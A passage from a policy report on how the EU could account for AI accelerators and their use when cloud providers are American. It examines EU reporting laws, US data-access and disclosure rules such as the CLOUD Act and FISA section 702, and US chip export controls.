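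New legislation could adapt the model fairly easily. It could designate any company that runs more than a certain number of accelerators in the EU, make its European subsidiary responsible for a regular inventory, and require large AI customers to report their own use. The supervisor could then compare the two sets of figures. It is harder to say whether this would work against a company that resisted, because the first designations are only a year old and most cloud companies want good relations with the supervisors of their banking customers.

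### Company registers and criminal evidence

The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, provides a list of companies, which a compute office would need at the start. Cloud and data centre providers must give national authorities their name, their address in the EU, contact details, the member states where they offer services and the ranges of internet addresses they use. The national authorities pass most of this on to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which keeps a register. A provider with no establishment in the EU must appoint a representative there.

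Officials can use the register to find out whom to write to, but not how many data centres or chips the company has. National authorities can also inspect important providers and demand documents, but only to check their cybersecurity. As with CADA, the member state where a cloud company has its main establishment takes the lead. For a company controlled from abroad, NIS2 has a workable series of tests for identifying that establishment. It is the EU establishment that takes most of the decisions on cybersecurity or, failing that, the one that carries out the cybersecurity work. If neither test settles the question, it is the one with the most employees. CADA could use similar tests.

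EU authorities might also get information through competition law. In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into whether two cloud providers should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates dominant online platforms. The Commission can demand company records under that law, but it is interested in whether customers can choose and switch suppliers.

The e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since August 2026, deals with data held abroad more directly than any of these. A judge or prosecutor in one member state can order a service provider in another to hand over electronic evidence for a criminal case, wherever the data is stored. A French prosecutor who needs a customer's account records from an American cloud provider can send the order to the provider's establishment or legal representative in the EU, even if the records are in Oregon. The provider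 normally has ten days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency. A provider that doesn't comply can be fined up to 2% of its worldwide turnover.

EU lawmakers have already accepted that a company offering services in Europe can be required to produce data held elsewhere. But an evidence order is for a particular criminal case, so a compute office couldn't use one to collect all customers' machine hours every month. Orders for traffic data and content generally require an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years, although the rules for basic subscriber details are looser. An order might help a prosecutor investigate a company that had given the office false figures, if member states made that a crime.

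Such an order can also conflict with the law of the country where the provider has its head office. The regulation has a procedure for a European court to review these conflicts.

### The AI Act and American developers

The AI Act seeks information about compute from AI developers. It applies to companies that place AI models on the EU market, wherever they are based and wherever they trained the model. Developers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, have to document the compute and time they used in training. Those outside the EU generally have to appoint a representative inside it. The EU's AI Office, part of the Commission, can ask for the documentation.

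The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. This is the only EU rule that requires companies to report amounts of AI computation directly. It also handles cross-border training runs better than an account of machines could. The French company that performed 4×10^25 FLOP in Dublin and 8×10^25 in Virginia would have to report a model that used 1.2×10^26 FLOP, and the Commission would not need a separate Irish figure to know that the model is above the threshold.

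The notification doesn't include the share of the work done in the EU, so authorities can't check it against the machines there. It also covers only part of what those machines do, since companies don't have to submit one for a model below the thresholds, a scientific simulation or the daily running of a chatbot. An American company that trained a model in Dublin for use only in the United States might have no duty under the Act, because it would not have placed the model on the EU market.

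Under the EU AI Act, a cloud provider has to document a model only if it also developed it. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all develop models, so each has to document its own. If a customer trained a model on Microsoft's machines, the Commission would have to ask the customer about it. Microsoft's billing records would be the natural way to check the answer, but the Act's powers to request information are directed at the company that made the model.

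The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can request information, evaluate a model, restrict the model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of €100 billion, the maximum fine would be €3 billion, six times the most it could owe in daily penalties under DORA.

These powers would be harder to use if the evidence were abroad. If the Commission wanted to know how a company in California contains its AI agents during tests, it would mostly need internal test records, many of which are presumably in the United States. The company might produce them to avoid losing the European market, which would give the Commission much of what it could learn from an inspection.

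The company might also refuse, arguing that its tests fall under the Act's exemption for research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. A developer could make the same argument to avoid discussing an unreleased model's training run.

### Which gaps could the EU close by itself?

Most gaps in an EU account of AI compute exist today because EU lawmakers haven't asked for the information. Fewer exist because the providers have their head offices in the US, but those are harder to close.

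| Gap | Main cause | What a new EU rule could do |
|---|---|---|
| No count of accelerators | Missing rule | Require one from every operator |
| Colocation customers' names absent | Missing rule | Require each holder of accelerators to report |
| Most data centres not reporting | Weak enforcement | Fund checks and apply penalties |
| No regular report of AI use | Missing rule | Require totals from providers and large customers |
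| Usage logs and staff in the United States | Foreign headquarters | Order the company to produce records, but not send inspectors |
| No independent check that those records are complete | Foreign headquarters | Require copies in the EU and compare them with customers' reports |

The EU could have a reasonable inventory of AI chips within a few years by adding a few lines to the energy reports and making operators file them. American ownership does not prevent this, because the chips are in the EU, the operators already have to report on the buildings, and inspectors could check the count on site.

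To account for how AI compute is used, the EU could order American providers to report on it. DORA and the e-Evidence Regulation are precedents for obtaining records held abroad. The EU could also require providers to keep a copy of their usage logs in the EU, so that inspectors could still read them if the head office stopped responding. But software controlled from the United States would still determine what went into the copy, and an inspector who suspected that a customer was missing would need to see the original system.

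## Can US law block disclosure to the EU, or give Washington access to the account?

US law could affect an EU account of AI compute in three ways. American authorities might obtain a cloud provider's records from Europe, US law might forbid the provider to give those records to the EU, and American authorities might gain access to the EU's own register. The CLOUD Act is mainly about the first, though public debate often treats all three as "the CLOUD Act problem". American access to a provider's records wouldn't make them less accurate, so a ban on disclosure would do the account far more harm. US law doesn't seem to ban disclosure of the records the EU would need most.

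### How US investigators obtain records held in Europe

The Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act of 2018 followed a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. US investigators had a warrant for a customer's account, and Microsoft argued that the warrant didn't cover messages in Ireland. The Supreme Court was about to decide the case when Congress passed the Act, which made the case moot, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*.

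Congress did this by amending the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which governs when communications and cloud companies must or may disclose information about their customers. The new clause, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2713*, requires a provider to disclose whatever is in its "possession, custody, or control", inside or outside the United States.

An American investigator who wants to know what a German AI company did on a US provider's machines in Frankfurt needs a warrant to read the company's files. A judge grants one only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. Usage records are easier to get. A court can order their disclosure if the investigator gives specific facts showing that they are relevant to a criminal investigation. A subpoena, which often doesn't need a judge's prior approval, is enough to get basic details such as the customer's name, the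 times and length of sessions, the type of service and the means of payment. These details overlap heavily with what a use account would record.

The provider then has to decide whether it controls the records. *Defining the Scope of 'Possession, Custody, or Control' for Privacy Issues* (2019) points out that the CLOUD Act never defines the phrase. US courts have long used it in civil lawsuits. Some courts ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain a document, and others ask whether the company can obtain it in practice. If engineers in Seattle can open the Frankfurt billing logs, the parent company would probably have control of them under either test.

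The Act isn't limited to American companies either. Microsoft's fact sheet *The CLOUD Act* says the law can cover any provider with enough business in the United States, though Microsoft has an obvious interest in the point. At Sines, that could include Nscale as well as Microsoft.

A provider can object that a demand is too broad, ask the investigator to go to the customer instead, or argue that disclosure would break foreign law. PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2703* summarises a procedure for the last of these, in which the provider has 14 days to file a motion and the court weighs American and foreign interests. The procedure covers only conflicts with the laws of governments that have a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. The EU has been negotiating one since 2019, so a provider that relies on EU law has to appeal to comity, the courtesy that courts show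 to foreign law, and the judge has more freedom to refuse.

At a French Senate inquiry on 10 June 2025, a senator asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, to guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French agreement. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reported that he said he couldn't, but added that it had never happened. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes a more direct statement from the hearing, "If we are compelled, we provide the data".

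His testimony establishes a legal duty, but it isn't evidence that such transfers are common. Microsoft's figures for 2025 suggest they are rare, at least for customers' files.

| Law enforcement requests about Microsoft's enterprise customers | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests worldwide | 168 | 190 |
| Cases in which Microsoft disclosed only non-content data | 46 | 49 |
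| Non-US customers whose content, stored abroad, went to US law enforcement | 5 | 3 |
| Of those customers, number in the EU (second half: EU or EFTA) | 1 | 1 |

Microsoft reports that the European customer in the first half of the year was a US government contractor. It also reports that none of the disclosures in the second half involved content that a business, school or public body kept on Azure, its main cloud platform.

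These figures are less informative about an account of compute, because the cross-border rows count only content, and billing and machine hours are non-content data. Microsoft doesn't publish how many of its 95 non-content disclosures that year concerned records held in Europe, though the number may well be small.

French deputies tried again in May 2026, questioning Microsoft, Google and Amazon together under oath. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), Cyrielle Chatelain, who was leading the inquiry's work, asked whether the companies would have to hand over data once an American judge had upheld a demand. Google's representative said it obeys judges in every country where it operates. Microsoft's representative did not answer directly, but said the company had never given up a European public administration's data and had had one case involving a private company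 in three years. Microsoft's representative was presumably speaking of France, since the company's own reports show two European customers in 2025 alone.

Amazon's representative testified that no request had led the company to give the US government data belonging to businesses or governments outside the United States, and that this count of zero included secret requests. Philippe Latombe, who chaired the inquiry, doubted that a company could publish exact numbers for demands it had to keep secret.

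### Intelligence agencies and section 702

American intelligence agencies have used a different law, section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Congress let it lapse on 12 June 2026, but existing court approvals and orders to companies stay in force until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains. The current approval runs until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026).

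Under section 702, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submitted to a special court their procedures for choosing targets and handling the information collected. If the court approved the procedures, the government could, for up to a year, direct providers to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad. No judge had to approve individual targets. A provider could challenge a directive in the same court, and the government could ask the court to enforce it. In 2008 the court ordered Yahoo to comply with directives issued under an earlier law, even though that law had expired. The government had threatened Yahoo with fines of at least $250,000 a day.

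The surveillance is much larger than the CLOUD Act disclosures. Michigan Public (2026) puts the number of foreigners affected each year in the hundreds of thousands. According to Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report*, FISA orders sought content from between 33,500 and 33,999 accounts in the first half of 2025. One person may have several accounts, and the report doesn't break them down by country. US law allows companies to publish only ranges, so outsiders can't work out how many of the accounts were European.

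Section 702 was designed to follow people's communications, so it is poorly suited to copying every customer's machine hours. It could still reveal a lot about compute if the target were an engineer who discussed training runs by email. A 2024 amendment extended the law to many companies with access to equipment that stores or transmits communications, probably including colocation firms. Microsoft notes that a presidential directive forbids using section 702 to give American businesses a commercial advantage. That should reassure European AI companies somewhat, though a president could withdraw the directive.

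If Congress doesn't renew section 702, the government will generally need a court order for each target after March 2027, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Most customers of a European cloud region are neither. But FISA's definition of a foreign power includes foreign governments and entities they openly control, so a national ministry keeping part of an EU register would qualify, and an EU agency might too. A lapse would therefore protect an AI start-up in Paris more than it would protect the officials who would keep its records.

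American access could damage the account indirectly. If a European defence company feared that Washington would learn how much compute it used, it might rent machines through a shell company in another country, and the EU would then record the machine hours against the wrong customer. Some European companies would avoid American providers, which would change what the account had to cover without making it less accurate.

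### Which records US law lets providers share with the EU

The Stored Communications Act also limits what providers may disclose, and it treats content much more strictly than usage records. *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* (civic-source) bars a company that offers computing services to the public from knowingly revealing content it stores or processes for customers, unless an exception applies. A foreign government's order qualifies as an exception only if that government has a CLOUD Act agreement. These agreements cover serious crime, so even if the EU negotiated one, it wouldn't help a compute office.

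For other customer records, the Act lets a provider make disclosures to "any person other than a governmental entity" (govinfo, *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*). The Act defines a governmental entity as a department or agency of the United States, or of a state or its subdivisions, so the term does not cover the European Commission. A provider may therefore give usage records to the Commission more freely than to the FBI.

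The more natural reading of US law is that providers may report usage records to the EU. A cautious company lawyer could object that in 2018 Congress added a separate exception for records ordered by governments with CLOUD Act agreements, which would seem unnecessary if every foreign government could already receive them. CustomsMobile's *Statutory Notes and Related Subsidiaries* also reprints a finding by Congress that US law "may prohibit" disclosures that foreign governments order. But an overlapping exception is weak evidence against an express definition, and the finding makes sense if it refers to content.

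| Information | Position under US disclosure law |
|---|---|
| Number, type and location of accelerators | Outside the Stored Communications Act, because it isn't customer information |
| Customer's name, machine hours and bills | The provider may disclose it to a foreign authority |
| Customer's code, training data and model weights | The provider generally may not disclose it without the customer's consent |
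| Existence of a FISA order | The provider may not disclose it |
| Classified US government work | The provider may not disclose it without US authorisation |

Content won't always be easy to distinguish from records. "Customer 4417 used 8,000 accelerators for 19 days" is clearly a record. If the customer named the job "protein-model-final" and uploaded a file describing it, the provider might treat the name and the file as content. An EU reporting form should therefore ask the provider for quantities and leave descriptions of the work to the customer.

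Customer consent is another way around the bar on disclosing content. The EU could require large customers to submit their own code to inspectors, or to authorise the provider to do so. It would rarely need this for routine reports, but it would need it for checks in which inspectors rerun a declared job on trusted machines. A customer based outside the EU might refuse.

### Secrecy orders and classified work

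US secrecy orders don't stop a provider from reporting a customer's machine hours to the EU. A US court can forbid a provider to reveal that it has received a warrant, and Microsoft says current law prohibits companies from ever disclosing a FISA order. These rules cover only the government's demand, so a provider can tell the EU that a customer used 10,000 accelerators without mentioning that the FBI has asked about the same customer. A conflict would arise only if the EU required providers to declare every foreign government that had seen their reports.

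Classified work for the US government could leave a gap in the record. US criminal law forbids contractors to reveal classified information without authorisation, and even the customer's identity may sometimes be secret. Amazon and Microsoft have built cloud regions for such work inside the United States, so probably little of it runs in commercial data centres in Europe. An EU rule would still need a provision for any that does.

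The provider could declare how many accelerators it was withholding from the use account, without saying why. If a site in Dublin had 60,000 accelerators and the provider withheld 3,000, inspectors could still count all 60,000 and know that the use account covered 95% of them. At 40% utilisation, the 3,000 withheld accelerators could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in a little over three months. The EU would need to limit how many accelerators a provider could withhold, or find a US official willing to confirm that they were being used for the US government. Euratom has a similar gap for defence material, but it mostly concerns the member states' own armed forces.

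### Warnings against following foreign rules

Since 2025 American officials have also discouraged companies from complying with European digital rules. In August 2025 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, wrote to more than a dozen technology companies. He warned that weakening Americans' privacy or censoring their speech to satisfy a foreign government might break the existing ban on unfair and deceptive practices. The letters set out his reading of current law and didn't create a new prohibition. Their warning also has little bearing on a count of chips in Frankfurt, which has little to do with Americans' privacy or speech.

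Other measures have targeted governments and officials. In a February 2025 memorandum, the president told US agencies to consider tariffs and other responses to foreign rules that burden American companies. In December 2025 the State Department imposed a visa ban on Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had overseen the EU's digital rules. Both were executive actions, not statutes, and neither barred companies from answering a European regulator.

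At the French hearing in May 2026, Latombe described a diplomatic cable from Secretary of State Marco Rubio that called for opposition to European regulation of technology companies. He asked the three companies whether they were applying it. Google's representative replied that they were economic actors, not government agents, and Microsoft's said the company follows the rules of each country where it works. A cable to diplomats wouldn't bind the companies, and nobody at the hearing claimed that it did.

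The closest thing to a direct ban is the PROTECT USA Act, a bill Senator Bill Hagerty introduced in March 2025. It would bar companies that matter to the US national interest, including many federal contractors, from complying with certain foreign rules on sustainability and supply chains. The hyperscalers all have federal contracts. The bill isn't about compute, but Congress could use the same design against an EU reporting duty and would only need to define the foreign rule and the companies covered.

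Such a ban would do more damage than all the access powers combined. The EU could still count machines on site, but it would receive American providers' usage records only from any companies willing to break US law. A president might try to achieve a similar result faster with emergency economic powers, but US law partly exempts the exchange of information from those powers, and companies would probably challenge the order in court.

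### Who could get into the EU's own register

A register would be more valuable than any one provider's logs because it would combine information from many companies. An official could use it to see which AI developers were growing, which companies shared a data centre and which declarations the inspectors doubted. If the EU kept the register on an American company's cloud, the CLOUD Act and FISA could apply to that company just as they do when it hosts any other customer's data. An EU treaty protocol makes the Union's archives inviolable, but it binds the member states, not the United States.

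Microsoft has promised to challenge any government's demand for foreign public-sector data. The EU could also encrypt the register and keep the keys, so that a provider ordered to hand over the register could supply only unreadable data. This works well for stored files but is harder when officials want to search and compare the entries, because the software usually has to decrypt them first.

The easier answer is to avoid hyperscalers. If the EU had two million accelerators and each entry took up a kilobyte, the inventory would be about 2 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Monthly records for 100,000 large jobs would add only about 1.2 gigabytes a year. An EU office could run the register on a few servers of its own, with copies in a second building.

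Officials would also need to keep the account's contents out of email and other office software that an American company runs. They would be tempted to send each other extracts, and an inspector's message about a suspicious site might reveal more than the site's entry in the account.

Besides the risk of disclosure, customers of US providers can lose access to their services, as the International Criminal Court's experience shows. President Trump imposed sanctions on the Court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025. That May, *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* (Quell, 2025), an Associated Press article, reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address, citing Court staff, and that he had moved to a Swiss provider.

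Microsoft disputes this description. Microsoft (2025) told Danish media that it had been in contact with the Court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection of its sanctioned official from Microsoft services", but had never stopped or suspended its services to the Court. Its president, Brad Smith, repeated the denial to journalists, according to Heise's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. In February 2026 a Microsoft executive went further, telling the British Parliament's Business and Trade Committee that the Court had decided to disconnect Khan (*Oral evidence*, 2026). Microsoft later asked to correct that evidence, so the 2025 statement is the safer guide to its position.

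In both accounts, the Court as a whole kept its service and a sanctioned official lost his, but the accounts differ on who was responsible. That difference may matter less to an EU compute office than the result, because an official sanctioned by Washington could be locked out either way. Scottish Legal News' *ICC to ditch Microsoft following US sanctions* reports that the Court has since decided to replace Microsoft's software with an open-source alternative.

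Even a register on EU servers wouldn't keep everything from Washington, because each company would have a copy of what it submitted. In February 2025 the Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives subpoenaed eight technology companies, including Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, for their communications with foreign governments about rules on online speech. The committee later published a report that drew on confidential documents from the companies. A committee could also subpoena correspondence about compute, and the US Constitution largely protects members of Congress who publish such material in their official work.

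House subpoenas lapse when a Congress ends, and control of both chambers changes in January 2027, so the present demands may not be pursued further. Future committees will still have the power to issue subpoenas, however. If one obtained the submissions of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it could reconstruct most of the commercial part of the register without accessing an EU computer.

An American provider already knows who its customers are, but the EU can still protect European companies' declarations, the comparisons between reports, and the inspectors' plans and suspicions. Its letters to providers should therefore reveal as little as possible about what other companies have said. A question such as "How many accelerators were in hall 3 on 4 May?" reveals less than a letter saying that a customer's figures don't match.

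### What EU counter-rules protect

EU law has three main defences against foreign demands, each covering a different kind of information. Article 32 of the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, protects non-personal data held in the EU, such as a company's machine hours. It requires cloud providers to take adequate technical, legal and organisational measures to prevent foreign governments from obtaining such data when that would conflict with EU or national law.

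Article 32 allows a provider to comply with a foreign demand that rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. Without an agreement, the provider may comply only if the foreign legal system requires the demand to be reasoned, proportionate and specific, and allows a court to review the provider's objection and consider interests that EU law protects. In either case, the provider must hand over only the minimum and normally tell the customer first, though it can delay telling the customer if law enforcement needs secrecy.

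An American court order for one German company's billing records might meet those conditions. A section 702 directive would be less likely to, since no judge approves the particular target and the customer never learns of it. The defence also applies only if disclosure would conflict with some other EU or national law. If the EU wants Article 32 to protect declarations to a compute office, the law creating the register should say clearly when a provider may not pass them to a foreign government.

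Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a foreign court's or authority's order for personal data, such as the name and login times of an engineer who rented the machines, is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement. The article still allows transfers abroad on the GDPR's other grounds, so a company may have a lawful way to hand over the data. Most of a compute account would concern companies and machines, which the GDPR doesn't protect.

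The EU Blocking Statute of 1996 forbids European companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex, which are mainly American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. The annex doesn't include the CLOUD Act or FISA, though the Commission could propose adding them. Because the statute binds companies incorporated in the EU, it would then cover a hyperscaler's Irish subsidiary but not the parent in Seattle.

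None of these rules obliges a company to give the EU anything. Article 32 and Article 48 restrict what a provider may send to Washington, so they would not help if Washington forbade the provider to report to Brussels. Only the Blocking Statute could apply directly to such a ban, and only after the EU had listed it.

### What a company does when orders conflict

A company facing contradictory orders will usually try to resolve the conflict. It can ask the American investigator to approach the customer instead, narrow the request to a few records, seek permission from the European authority, or go to court. If those steps fail, it has to decide which law to break.

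Providers often say that they can avoid the conflict through technology. Amazon's representative told the French inquiry that a company can only supply data to which it has technical access, and that its systems keep its staff out of customers' data. That may be a good answer to a demand for a model's weights, but it doesn't work for usage records, because providers need to read those to bill their customers.

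American courts can order a company to disclose information even when foreign law forbids it. In a 1987 case involving French aircraft makers, the US Supreme Court held that a French law against supplying evidence to foreign courts didn't prevent an American judge from ordering the companies to supply it. The judge should weigh the importance of the information, how specific the request is, where the information came from, whether there is another way to get it, and both countries' interests. A court could therefore order a company to disclose information from an EU register even if the company made a respectable case for protecting it.

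European courts also recognise that companies can face conflicting US and EU obligations. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary that had ended an Iranian bank's contracts, apparently because of US sanctions. The Court said that national judges applying the Blocking Statute must consider whether complying with it would cause the company disproportionate economic loss. Deutsche Telekom earned about half its turnover in the United States, and an American hyperscaler could make the same argument even more easily.

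The possible penalties are large on both sides. Under the GDPR, an unlawful transfer can cost up to 4% of worldwide turnover, or €4 billion for a company with turnover of €100 billion. An American court can hold a company in contempt and keep increasing the fine until it obeys. Directors and engineers at the head office also live where US marshals can enforce court orders against them, which probably gives American orders more force than the fines alone would.

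US law currently appears to let companies file routine reports on usage, so they have little reason to choose between obeying US and EU law. If Congress banned such reports and the EU added the ban to the Blocking Statute, EU law would require the Irish subsidiary to report. But the US parent could cut off the subsidiary's access to the logs, leaving its managers unable to comply however heavily the EU fined them.

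## How do US export controls affect what the EU can count and demand?

American law also governs the chips themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which advanced chips need an export licence, and its rules still apply after a chip reaches Europe. The rules don't stop the EU from counting chips, but they give some companies a reason to hide who holds or rents them, and they give the US government a way to punish the EU for demanding an account of them.

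### Rules that follow the chip

A company may need a US licence to ship a chip out of the United States, to move it between two foreign countries, or to pass it to a new user within one country. Sending a server from Dublin to Frankfurt is a "reexport" under US law, and selling it to another company in Dublin is an "in-country transfer". Whether either needs a licence depends on the chip, the recipient and the purpose.

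Factories in Taiwan make most advanced accelerators, so many never pass through the United States. BIS covers them through its foreign direct product rule, which applies to foreign goods made with certain American technology or software. The same principle applies to products made in the EU. Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes how two German subsidiaries of Bosch made sensors and software using equipment derived from US technology. Bosch needed American licences for these products because it knew they were going to the Chinese company Huawei or its affiliates. BIS fined Bosch about $36 million in June 2026.

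US export controls also depend on who owns the recipient. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a company with a Chinese head office or ultimate parent, even at a site outside China. Supplying a Chinese cloud provider in Frankfurt therefore requires a US licence, even for chips that a German company in the same city can buy without one.

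### The account Washington planned in 2025

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a much broader rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave one of the rule's aims as ensuring that "the world's AI runs on American rails". The rule itself, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exemptions for some buyers. It was also meant to give the US government "visibility into the locations, end users, and end uses" of the chips.

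The rule treated some EU member states differently from others. The table combines the text of the rule with the country lists in Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025).

| Group | EU members | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt allies | Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Spain, Sweden | No licence for companies from exempt countries that certified compliance |
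| Middle group | The other 16 | Licences up to a national ceiling, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies |
| Arms-embargoed countries | Cyprus | Presumption that BIS would refuse |

Portugal was in the middle group, where the national ceiling for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000, and the ceiling equalled roughly 49,000 H100s. The Sines campus now has about 32,000 H100-equivalents, two thirds of that ceiling, and Epoch AI projects that it will have more than nine times the ceiling by late 2027. Portugal could have doubled its allocation by making security commitments to the US government, but the doubled allocation still wouldn't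 have covered the projected capacity.

Large companies could avoid the national ceilings by becoming approved operators. An approved company from the United States or another exempt country could install chips almost anywhere, as long as no more than 25% of its computing power was outside the exempt countries and no more than 7% was in any one non-exempt country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. A US company with 2 million H100-equivalents could therefore have had up to 1 million abroad, including up to 140,000 in Portugal.

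These percentages applied to chips that a company or its corporate group owned. At Sines they would have applied to Nscale, the chips' owner, and not to Microsoft. The American rule therefore raised the same problem as an EU account, which is how to decide whose compute it is.

As a condition of approval, BIS required companies to submit a "complete facility-specific chip accounting" every February and August, covering chips bought, transferred, installed, lost, broken and resold. They also had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries under their authorisation, keep records for five years and cooperate with audits of their facilities. These requirements resemble Euratom's system of inventory change reports and inspections, and would have given Washington far more information than Brussels gets from the EU's energy reports.

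The account would still have had gaps. The text can be read as limiting the site-by-site list to the exempt countries, although BIS had little reason to leave out the countries it trusted less. A company that built only in exempt countries such as Germany and Ireland didn't need approval, so it didn't have to file the twice-yearly inventory. It needed only a one-time certification, which its supplier had to report to BIS for certain large orders. The hyperscalers would probably have sought approval anyway, because they build in many countries.

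The rule also required approved operators to know something about how customers used their machines. An operator needed permission to rent out machines for training a closed model with 10^26 FLOP or more if the customer was from outside the exempt countries. If the French company that trained a model with 1.2×10^26 FLOP in Dublin and Virginia had been Polish, its American cloud provider would have needed permission. The provider would have had to find out who owned the customer and estimate the size of the job. An EU account of compute use would need the same information.

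BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most of the duties began, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The US government therefore presumably never received the inventories it had planned. But GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, pointed out that the rule remained in the regulations. BIS formally removed most of it only on 19 November 2026.

### What applies in December 2026

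The regulation that removed the Diffusion Rule also replaced the worldwide licence requirement with one that covers a shorter list of countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that exporters need licences to send advanced chips to countries that BIS already considered risky, and now also to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Exporters therefore don't need a licence to supply most buyers in the EU. But BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule, so chips made in Taiwan for a European data centre are still subject to American law.

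The most important change for an EU use account concerns cloud customers. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS decided in 2009 that renting out computing power wasn't an export. A Chinese company that couldn't buy H100s could therefore rent them in Frankfurt. BIS (2026) said the new rule was meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around the restrictions on shipping chips.

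Suppliers now need a licence if they know that chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies with a head office or ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. That is equivalent to about 750 H100s, which would take about 13 months to perform 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Data centres that operate as a linked system are counted together, and the rule also applies if an operator starts serving such customers after receiving the chips. Operators already above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

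This applies to European as well as American operators, so both will need to learn who ultimately owns their large customers and how much compute those customers have. An EU office could ask for the same information and get a better account of how compute is used, with little extra work.

The licence requirement could also make the account less accurate. A Chinese company that wants 2,000 accelerators in Frankfurt now has a reason to rent them through several European shell companies, and a provider that wants the business has a reason not to ask questions. If the customers give Brussels the same false names they give the provider, comparing their reports with the provider's won't reveal the deception. The ban on selling chips to Chinese-owned companies creates a similar incentive to conceal the final holder, but in that case inspectors can look for missing chips.

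As introduced in Congress in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would require exporters, within 180 days of enactment, to equip controlled accelerators with a means of verifying their location. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. Such a law would probably give Nvidia and the US government better information about chips in Europe than they have now, but it wouldn't give the EU access to that information. The EU would need its own agreement with the manufacturers, or a rule requiring chips sold in Europe to respond to location checks from European servers too.

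The US also makes agreements with other governments on AI exports. In a joint trade statement of August 2025, the EU said it planned to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and adopt security requirements in line with American ones. *Europe's Sovereignty Stack*, a 2026 brief from the US-based International Center for Law & Economics, notes that the EU moved in June 2026 to join Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure the supply of chips and minerals. Neither step created a shared register of accelerators.

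### Does Washington know more than Brussels?

The US government probably doesn't have a full list of accelerators in Europe either. Most deliveries to the EU need no licence, so BIS receives no application showing where the chips will go. US customs authorities receive export declarations for goods leaving the United States, but not for servers shipped directly from Taiwan to Rotterdam.

BIS receives some information from chip factories. A rule published in the Federal Register (2025), which Miller Chevalier reports is still in effect, requires factories to examine new customers more closely and report on some transactions. These customers are companies that design chips, so the reports contain little information about which data centre a chip ends up in. BIS can also require much more through licences. When it relaxed its policy on some sales to China and Macau in January 2026, its conditions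 included lists of remote users. It would need a new rule to collect the same information about ordinary sales to Europe.

The US government's advantage is how quickly it could get information. Exporters generally have to keep records of their transactions for five years and show them to BIS on request, and Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are all headquartered in the United States. An American official could probably compile a rough list of large European buyers from a few companies' sales records. The list would be less reliable beyond the first sale, since chips often pass through resellers.

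The EU has better access to the data centres than the US does, because it receives their energy reports and national authorities can inspect them. If US and EU officials pooled the information they could obtain, they could compare sales with installed machines.

The EU can't order the Commerce Department to share its records. US law keeps information from licence applications confidential, although the secretary of commerce can release it in the national interest. It would be easier to get the information from the companies. An EU law could require anyone who reports accelerators in Europe to a foreign government to send the EU the same figures. There would be few such reports for now, but if Washington revived the twice-yearly inventory or required location checks, the EU would get that data too.

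### What inspectors may see

Export controls cover technical knowledge as well as goods. Under the American rules, a company "releases" controlled technology if it lets a foreigner inspect an item in a way that reveals how to develop, produce or use it. A company could therefore argue that it needs a licence before European inspectors enter its data centre.

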